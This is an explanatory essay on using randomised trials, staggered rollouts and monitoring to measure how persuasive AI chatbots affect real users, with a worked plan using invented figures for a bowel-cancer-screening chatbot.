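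Randomised encouragement suits a chatbot that is already open to everyone. Researchers send an invitation or a free month's subscription to a random half of a group and follow both halves. They don't have to hide anything about the chatbot or deny anyone access. If 30% of the invited half and 20% of the other half use it, comparing the halves gives the complier effect, which is the chatbot's effect on the one person in ten who used it because of the invitation.

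The comparison leaves out people who would have used the chatbot anyway. For a companion chatbot, these may be the lonely users a safety evaluator worries about most. Because the difference in uptake is so small, researchers would also need about 100 times as many participants as in a trial where everyone follows their assignment. And it would be odd to encourage people to use something because one suspects it harms them. Researchers could instead encourage a random half of existing users to stop using the chatbot for a month.

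Developers often release a product in stages, which lets researchers compare people who have it with those who don't yet, with little extra effort. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people with experience of trials that measure how AI access affects human performance. One called staggered rollouts an underused opportunity, since companies can't give a new technology to everyone at once anyway.

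If the developer chooses the order at random, the later groups serve as controls until their turn comes. If it starts with certain regions for technical reasons, researchers have to compare changes over time. Suppose support for a policy rises from 50 to 54 in the early regions and from 48 to 51 in the late ones. The estimated effect is 4 − 3 = 1 point. This assumes that support would otherwise have changed by the same amount in both sets of regions, and an election in one of the regions could easily make that assumption false.

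Either version can estimate the effect of the release on everyone who gets access, including people who never use the product. But the comparison ends when the last group gets access, so a three-month rollout can't detect a harm that takes a year to develop. It also leaves out people in countries where the company doesn't launch.

A developer can test a feature already in service by withdrawing it from a random half of accounts. For example, it could stop an assistant from recommending the company's own investment fund to those users. Nobody would receive more persuasion than before, so this is probably the easiest of these field tests to defend.

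A withdrawal trial measures how quickly an influence wears off, so it can understate how strong the influence was. If the recommendations have kept users 10 points more favourable to the fund, and 40% of that effect remains a month after the recommendations stop, the two groups will differ by only 6 points. The trial also excludes anyone who has already left the product, including people who left because it had harmed them. Losing a feature could itself distress users who are attached to a companion chatbot.

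These last three designs reduce the need for deception, but they still require consent. A company that randomises who gets a feature is still experimenting on its customers, and it needs a legitimate way to learn what they later believed or bought.

### Models that change during a trial

A field trial can take so long that the model being tested is no longer available in the same form by the end. A developer can alter a model, its safety filters or its hidden instructions without telling the researchers. One person interviewed by Paskov and colleagues, who worked on a cybersecurity study, noticed that nominally the same model had begun to refuse more requests. Most of the studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed concerned biology, computing or other skills rather than persuasion, and only one interviewee worked at an AI company, but developers can make the same unannounced changes during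 a trial of persuasion.

Paskov and colleagues distinguish updates that reach only some participants at a given time from updates that reach everyone at once. In the first case, people in the treatment group no longer receive the same treatment, which threatens the comparison. In the second, the comparison may stay fair, but the result describes a changing system over a particular period. Suppose 60% of a trial's conversations use a version that moves people 2 points, and the rest use a newer one that moves them 7. The average is 4 points, which is wrong for both versions. A developer that keeps the newer version and relies on this average would underestimate its effect by almost half.

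The interviewees suggested that providers guarantee researchers a fixed snapshot of the model for the length of the study, and *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* also recommends fixing the version. Researchers would need the provider's cooperation, and a year-long study would give a precise answer about a model that the public may no longer be using. Researchers who want to follow the live product could enrol and randomise new users every week, so that each version has its own control group. They would then have less data on each version and would still lack long follow-up for the newest one.

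Users also change over time. One interviewee complained that people confuse how well the public can use AI today with how well the public would use the same model a few years after launch. People may become harder to persuade as they learn to recognise one-sided arguments, or easier to persuade as they get used to asking an assistant about everything. A second trial a year later could not separate these changes from any change in the model unless the researchers had kept the old model to test alongside the new one.

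Paskov and colleagues conclude that no single study can settle whether a system is safe. They recommend combining several study designs, and adding forecasts and scenarios when the question changes too fast to be answered by a study. This is sensible, but anyone deciding whether to release a system next month would have to rely mostly on short experiments.

### Testing before release and monitoring after it

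Medicine evaluates drugs in two stages. Companies test a drug in trials before approval, and doctors and patients report suspected side effects once it is on sale, because trials can miss those that are rare or slow to appear. These reports have no control group, and nobody knows how many cases go unreported, so they are better for identifying possible side effects than for measuring their risk.

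Persuasion is harder to monitor in this way. People misled by a chatbot think they have learned something, so they don't report a problem as a patient with a rash would. The developer would have to look for the harm, for example by searching transcripts, as Sharma and colleagues did, or by surveying a random sample of users every few months. It would also need a comparison group without access to the chatbot to learn what those users would have believed otherwise. A staggered rollout can provide such a group for a while, which is a good reason to plan the monitoring before launch.

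A chatbot company can respond to problems faster than a drug maker because it can restore an earlier version without recalling products from pharmacies and homes. This makes it more reasonable to leave some questions to be answered after release, as long as the harm is reversible and someone is looking for it. For irreversible harms, such as lost savings, laboratory evidence gathered before release deserves more weight, even if it comes from somewhat artificial conditions.

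### What current rules require

None of the main rules for developers requires a randomised trial of persuasion among real users. Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's framework, from April 2026, requires an assessment of dangerous capabilities before a new frontier model's first external release, with exceptions for low-risk releases such as those to a few trusted testers. A later version of the model needs another assessment if it has new abilities that could undermine the earlier judgement. The company can meet these requirements with laboratory studies.

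Google DeepMind considers evidence from real use mainly after release, when monitoring and incident reports may lead it to revise its assessment. Its framework doesn't specify a study design or a deadline for this. The framework recommends fairly moderate security for manipulative models, partly because the company expects manipulation to do harm more slowly than some other threats. Slower harm leaves more time to react, but it is also harder to notice and to trace to a chatbot.

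OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025), by contrast, tracks three areas of dangerous capability, and persuasion isn't among them. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the company would handle persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. Those investigations examine real accounts, but catching an influence operation doesn't show how many people it persuaded. Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a wider social and regulatory issue instead of a core risk.

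In May 2026, OpenAI added a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers systemic risks under the EU AI Act. To follow the EU's code of practice in full, OpenAI would have to assess harmful manipulation, even though its older framework leaves persuasion out.

The AI Act regulates conduct more than evidence. Jaidka and Ahmed summarise Article 5 as banning systems that use purposefully manipulative techniques to distort people's behaviour and impair their ability to make informed decisions. The ban applies only where significant harm results or is reasonably likely. A field trial would help a regulator prove a breach, but the article doesn't require developers to run one.

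Article 50, which took effect on 2 August 2026, requires chatbot providers to ensure that people know they are interacting with an AI. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr found that a notice of this kind left persuasion unchanged, while the notice that halved the effect goes beyond what the article requires. A laboratory test in which participants know they are talking to an AI, but don't know its goal, is therefore close to the minimum disclosure required in the EU. A company repeating the Zurich experiment on European users with its own chatbot would probably have to label the chatbot as an AI first.

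The EU code comes closest to requiring evidence from users, because it combines the duty to assess manipulation with monitoring after release. But the role of real-world information in those assessments was still unsettled in July 2026. Usage logs and incident reports would count as real-world information, but neither includes a control group. Regulators could get a control group with little extra effort by asking developers that already release models in stages to randomize the order in which users get access.

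## How a complete evaluation would be planned

Randomising the order of a release helps only if someone has decided beforehand which results would stop the release. In the following illustrative plan, which uses invented figures, a national health service wants to add a chatbot to its app to correct false beliefs about bowel-cancer screening, such as the belief that only people with symptoms need a test.

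### The decision and the largest tolerable harm

The service has to decide whether to offer the chatbot to 3 million app users who are due for a home stool test and have let researchers use their health records. About half would return the test within three months with only the existing web page. The benefit estimand is the difference in that share between everyone offered the chatbot and everyone offered only the page. The service expects 20% of people offered the chatbot to use it and hopes that their return rate will rise by 5 percentage points, which would raise the rate among everyone offered it by 1 point. A smaller benefit wouldn't justify the cost, so the trial doesn't have to detect one.

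People will also ask the chatbot about other things. A man on blood thinners might ask whether they will spoil the test and come away thinking he should stop taking them. The harm estimand is therefore the same comparison for the share of people who go without a prescribed medicine for a month against medical advice. Suppose 2% do so in any three months. The service will tolerate at most one extra case per 100 users, which is 0.2 percentage points across everyone offered the chatbot, because that group includes people who don't use it.

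For 3 million people, that means accepting up to 6,000 extra treatment interruptions in the hope of 30,000 extra tests. Schumi and Wittes (2011), in *Through the looking glass*, suggest that doctors or patient groups could help choose such a margin, but warn that a regulator may want firmer justification than their opinions. Doctors and patient groups should at least see both totals before anyone agrees to 0.2.

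One large trial of AI in medicine has already worked this way. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, randomly assigned 105,934 Swedish women to breast screening with or without AI support. The feared harm was that more cancers would go undetected at screening and appear later, and the researchers decided in advance that the trial would pass only if it ruled out an increase of 20% or more. The rate of these cancers with AI was 0.88 times the rate without it (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The trial therefore passed, although the data can't rule out an increase of up to 18%.

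### Hostile tests and a controlled experiment

Testers first try to make the chatbot produce harmful output. They pose as frightened patients with symptoms, as people who want permission to stop their medicine, and as campaigners who need a leaflet against screening. If an ordinary question produces dangerous advice, the developers fix the chatbot and the testers start again. If only an elaborate jailbreak works, and it yields nothing that a campaigner couldn't get from an open model, the evaluation continues and the monitoring team receives the jailbreak's wording. Finding no failures doesn't establish a rate of harm, so *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* treats such testing as a complement to randomised trials.

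The service can base its controlled experiment on the trial described in *Effects of Static and Conversational AI-Generated Messages on Colorectal Cancer Screening Intent* (2025), which recruited adults aged 45 to 75 who had never been screened or weren't sure whether they had. The trial compared a chatbot, a single AI-written message, expert-written material and a neutral text. The service would use the same four groups and ask about intentions, but would also post everyone a test kit and count how many kits are returned.

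Sceptics make up 15% of the app's users, but the service recruits enough of them to fill half of every group because it wants to know whether the chatbot affects them differently. Where there are no earlier results, the guidelines recommend planning for an effect of 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations. Detecting an average effect of 0.3 would take about 370 people per group. Detecting a difference of 0.3 between the effects on sceptics and on others would take about four times as many, or 1,490 per group. If only 15% of participants were sceptics, it would take nearly double that number.

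If the chatbot makes sceptics less willing to be screened, or does no better than the expert-written material, the service drops the chatbot. If the single message works as well as the chatbot, the service should publish the message, because doctors can check one text much more thoroughly than a million conversations.

A good result would still support only a narrow claim. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* (2025) reports that conversations with AI can correct particular beliefs without making people better at judging new claims in the long term. The follow-up survey should therefore include a few false claims that the chatbot never discussed. Otherwise, the people running the service might wrongly conclude that it teaches users to spot false medical claims.

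### Forecasting the effect on users

Suppose the chatbot raises the share who return the test by 2 points among sceptics and by 7 points among others, compared with the expert-written material. Reweighting those effects to the app's population would give about 6 points. But sceptics may be keener to start an argument than other people are to read about stool tests. If 40% of the people who open the chatbot are sceptics, the forecast for users is

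0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × 7 = 5 points

which is exactly what the service hoped for. The forecast is very imprecise, however. With 1,490 people per group, its 95% interval runs from about 1.3 to 8.7 points, even if the 40% is right. The service can abandon the chatbot at this stage if the whole interval lies below 5 points, but it can't use the forecast in place of a field trial.

The service also needs to measure likely uptake instead of relying on the figure it hopes for. It can show the invitation to a few thousand app users and count how many start a conversation. Doyle, in *Quick guide to power calculations*, warns that researchers often assume too much uptake and that the required sample size is very sensitive to it. If far fewer than 20% start a conversation, the service should rewrite the invitation before paying for a trial.

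### How many people the rollout needs

Researchers have already randomised people inside a health product. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) describes a comparison of two versions of an assistant with a plainer chatbot, offered to 5,960 American adults in the Google Health App. Straight after the conversation, users reported how prepared they felt. The screening rollout needs far more people, because its outcomes come months later and most of the people counted will never open the chatbot.

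Hickey, Grant and colleagues (2018), in *Statistical primer*, give a formula for comparing two proportions:

n = [a√(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + b√(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

- n is the number of people in each group.
- p₁ and p₂ are the shares with the outcome in the two groups, and p̄ is their average.
- a depends on how strong the evidence must be. It is 2.807 for a p-value below 0.005, which chance alone would produce less than once in 200 trials.
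- b depends on the power, the chance of detecting a real difference. It is 1.282 for 90%.

If everyone offered the chatbot used it, the shares would be 50% and 55%, and

n = [2.807√(2 × 0.525 × 0.475) + 1.282√(0.5 × 0.5 + 0.55 × 0.45)]² / 0.05² ≈ 3,330

At 20% uptake the difference is only 1 point. It is five times smaller, so the trial needs about 25 times as many people.

Harm needs a separate calculation, because the service has to rule out an increase instead of finding one. *Clinical Trial Assessment Principles of National Class III Medical Devices in China* gives a formula for this. When the true rate is the same in both groups, it becomes

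n = (1.960 + 1.282)² × 2p(1 − p) / margin²

With a rate of 2% and a margin of 0.2 percentage points, the formula gives 10.51 × 0.0392 / 0.002², or about 103,000 people per group. The formula isn't meant for rates very close to zero, but the approximation is good with about 2,000 cases in each group.

| Uptake | Per group, to detect the benefit | Per group, to rule out the harm |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3,330 | 4,120 |
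| 50% | 13,400 | 16,500 |
| 20% | 83,600 | 103,000 |
| 10% | 334,000 | 412,000 |

In the World Bank's *Take-up and the Inverse-Square Rule for Power Calculations Revisited*, the economist David McKenzie explains that the required sample size is proportional to one over the square of uptake. Uptake was 0.8% in one of his own financial education experiments, which would multiply the required sample by more than 15,000. The rule overstates the sample needed if the people who gain most are also the most likely to take part, because lower uptake then comes with a larger effect per user. It understates the sample if those people are the least likely to take part, as might be true of people who distrust doctors.

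The harm calculation determines the size of the rollout. At the end, the service computes a 95% interval for the difference in interrupted treatment and checks whether the entire interval is below 0.2 points.

| Interrupted treatment with the offer | Without it | Difference (95% interval), in points | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.05% | 2.00% | 0.05 (−0.07 to 0.17) | Pass |
| 2.10% | 2.00% | 0.10 (−0.02 to 0.22) | Fail |

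Neither difference is statistically significant, yet only the first passes. The figure of 103,000 people is also based on the assumption that the chatbot does no harm. If it caused 0.05 points of harm, which the service has said it would accept, the evaluation would need almost 1.8 times as many people for a 90% chance of passing.

### Users who influence each other

A woman who learns from the chatbot that she needs the test will probably tell her husband, who may be in the other group. This spillover shrinks the measured difference between the groups. Harmful advice spreads the same way, so if people without the chatbot experience a quarter of its harm through relatives, a true increase of 0.2 points will look like 0.15.

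The service can reduce this spillover by randomising neighbourhoods instead of people, so that spouses and next-door neighbours get the same offer. It then correctly counts the husband's test as an effect of the release. Some spillover will remain, because people also talk to relatives elsewhere, such as a sister in another city.

Randomising by group requires more people because neighbours resemble each other. They may share a doctor or a pharmacy, so the twentieth person on a street provides less new information than a stranger would. The research network J-PAL calls the correlation between people in the same group the intra-cluster correlation. If each group has m people and the correlation is ρ, researchers multiply the sample by the design effect:

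1 + (m − 1) × ρ

With 20 app users in each neighbourhood and a correlation of 0.02, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.02 = 1.38. The rollout therefore needs about 142,000 people, or 7,100 neighbourhoods, in each group. In total, that is still under a tenth of the app's users. But a correlation of 0.05 would raise the number to about 201,000 people per group, so the service should estimate the correlation from old prescription records before setting the sample size.

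### Looking at the results early

The service offers the chatbot in three equal waves, three months apart, and compares the groups after each wave. This lets it learn about the chatbot's effects before exposing all 142,000 people. But each additional comparison increases the chance of a false positive. With three comparisons and the usual 5% threshold at each, a chatbot with no effect would show a statistically significant benefit or harm about 11% of the time.

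*Samples in randomized clinical trials with interim analysis* (Saaibi Meléndez, Botero-Rodríguez and Rincón Rodríguez, 2023) describes several corrections for repeated analyses. Pocock's method raises the threshold for significance equally at every analysis. The O'Brien–Fleming method sets it very high at first and lowers it later. The next table gives the increase in interrupted treatment that would count as significant after the first wave.

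| Method | Across everyone offered the chatbot | Among users, at 20% uptake |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.21 points | 1.0 points |
| Pocock | 0.24 points | 1.2 points |
| O'Brien–Fleming | 0.37 points | 1.9 points |

Drug trials usually require more evidence to stop early for benefit than for harm, according to ICH's 1998 guideline on trial statistics. In this plan, a good result never ends the trial early, because stopping would leave too few people to rule out harm. The service doesn't correct for repeated testing when it checks for harm, so a chatbot that causes no harm has about a 5% chance of triggering a false alarm over the three waves. A false alarm would lead to a pause of a few weeks while doctors read transcripts. Pausing for harm can't make the final safety test easier to pass.

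The people who built the chatbot shouldn't see these comparisons. If they learned that the first wave was going badly, they might quietly change the chatbot's instructions for the second. ICH's guideline recommends that an independent committee see the results and that everyone else learn only whether the trial will continue, stop or change. The committee, which is separate from the ethics board that approved the trial, should have written procedures and keep records of its meetings. For a chatbot, it would need at least a statistician, a doctor and someone who can tell a model fault from a badly worded question.

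The service's own staff can still check uptake, because doing so does not reveal the chatbot's effect. If only 15% of people use the chatbot, the margin of one case per 100 users becomes 0.15 percentage points across everyone offered the chatbot, and the trial needs about 1.8 times as many people as planned. The protocol should specify in advance that the service will enlarge the later waves if this happens.

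### Wider release and new versions

If the rollout shows a clear benefit and rules out the harm, the service releases the chatbot to everyone except the trial's control group. Those 142,000 people keep the web page for another year and serve as a comparison group for harms that take longer to appear. The monitoring team searches samples of conversations for the wording that the hostile testers found. If uptake rises well above 20%, the committee rechecks the harm against the margin.

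The service repeats the hostile tests and a short experiment on each new version of the model before it replaces the old one. The experiment should compare every version with the control group, not with the previous version, because small increases in harm can add up. Schumi and Wittes call this problem "biocreep" in drug trials, where each new drug is slightly worse than the last, until the newest may be no better than a placebo. If each version were compared only with the one before, with a margin of 0.2 points, five updates could add a full point of harm without a single failed test. If the harm relative to the control group exceeds the margin, the service restores the last version that passed.

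### What to record and report

Several of the 33 guidelines in *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* apply here. Before the first wave, the service should publicly register its protocol, including one primary outcome, the smallest effect worth having and the rules for stopping. During the trial, it should log the model version, the instructions and how much each person used the chatbot. Afterwards, it should publish the correlation within neighbourhoods to help the next team plan its sample. It should also disclose who paid for the study and whether an AI company supplied the model. Under the guidelines, the intention-to-treat effect is the main result and the complier effect is a secondary check.

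They recommend measuring harm the same way in both groups and reporting how often each harm occurred, how severe it was and how long it lasted, whether or not the difference between groups is significant. They also suggest treating unequal dropout as a possible sign of harm.

If the rollout goes as the service hoped, the guidelines' template for a properly limited claim would give a statement like this: "In app users due for bowel-cancer screening, the offer of this version of the chatbot raised the share who returned a test within three months by 1.0 percentage points (95% interval 0.6 to 1.4), compared with the existing web page. Any claim about other health beliefs, other countries or later versions needs further evidence." If a press officer cuts the second sentence, readers may assume that the chatbot also works for vaccines.

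Nobody has yet tested whether following the guidelines improves studies, as their authors acknowledge. But most of the individual practices have long been used in medicine and economics, so the untested part is mainly their combination.

### Whether p < 0.005 suits the detection of harm

The guidelines set a significance threshold of 0.005 for new claims about AI's effects because early false positives could set bad precedents in a young field. They allow a looser threshold for direct replications and for very large registered trials, such as this rollout. The strict threshold is still feasible and sensible for testing the chatbot's benefit. The service is about to spend public money on millions of people, so a chatbot that has no effect should have very little chance of being judged useful.

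The threshold for an alarm about harm should be looser. If the chatbot increases interrupted treatment by 0.2 points, the full rollout has an 89% chance of detecting it at a threshold of 0.05, but only a 64% chance at 0.005. ICH's guideline says that in safety analyses, missing a real effect "is usually of more concern" than a false alarm. A looser threshold produces more false alarms, especially if the service tracks 20 possible harms at once, so an alarm should lead to a pause and an investigation rather than cancellation of the chatbot.

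A stricter significance threshold protects the public when the claim being tested is that the chatbot is safe. In the test against the margin, a chatbot that causes exactly 0.2 points of harm has a 2.5% chance of passing. Lowering the threshold to 0.005 reduces that chance to 0.25%, but the rollout would need about 1.6 times as many people, or roughly 226,000 per group. The larger rollout is probably excessive for a chatbot about stool tests, but it may well be justified for one that advises people on whether to stop taking insulin.
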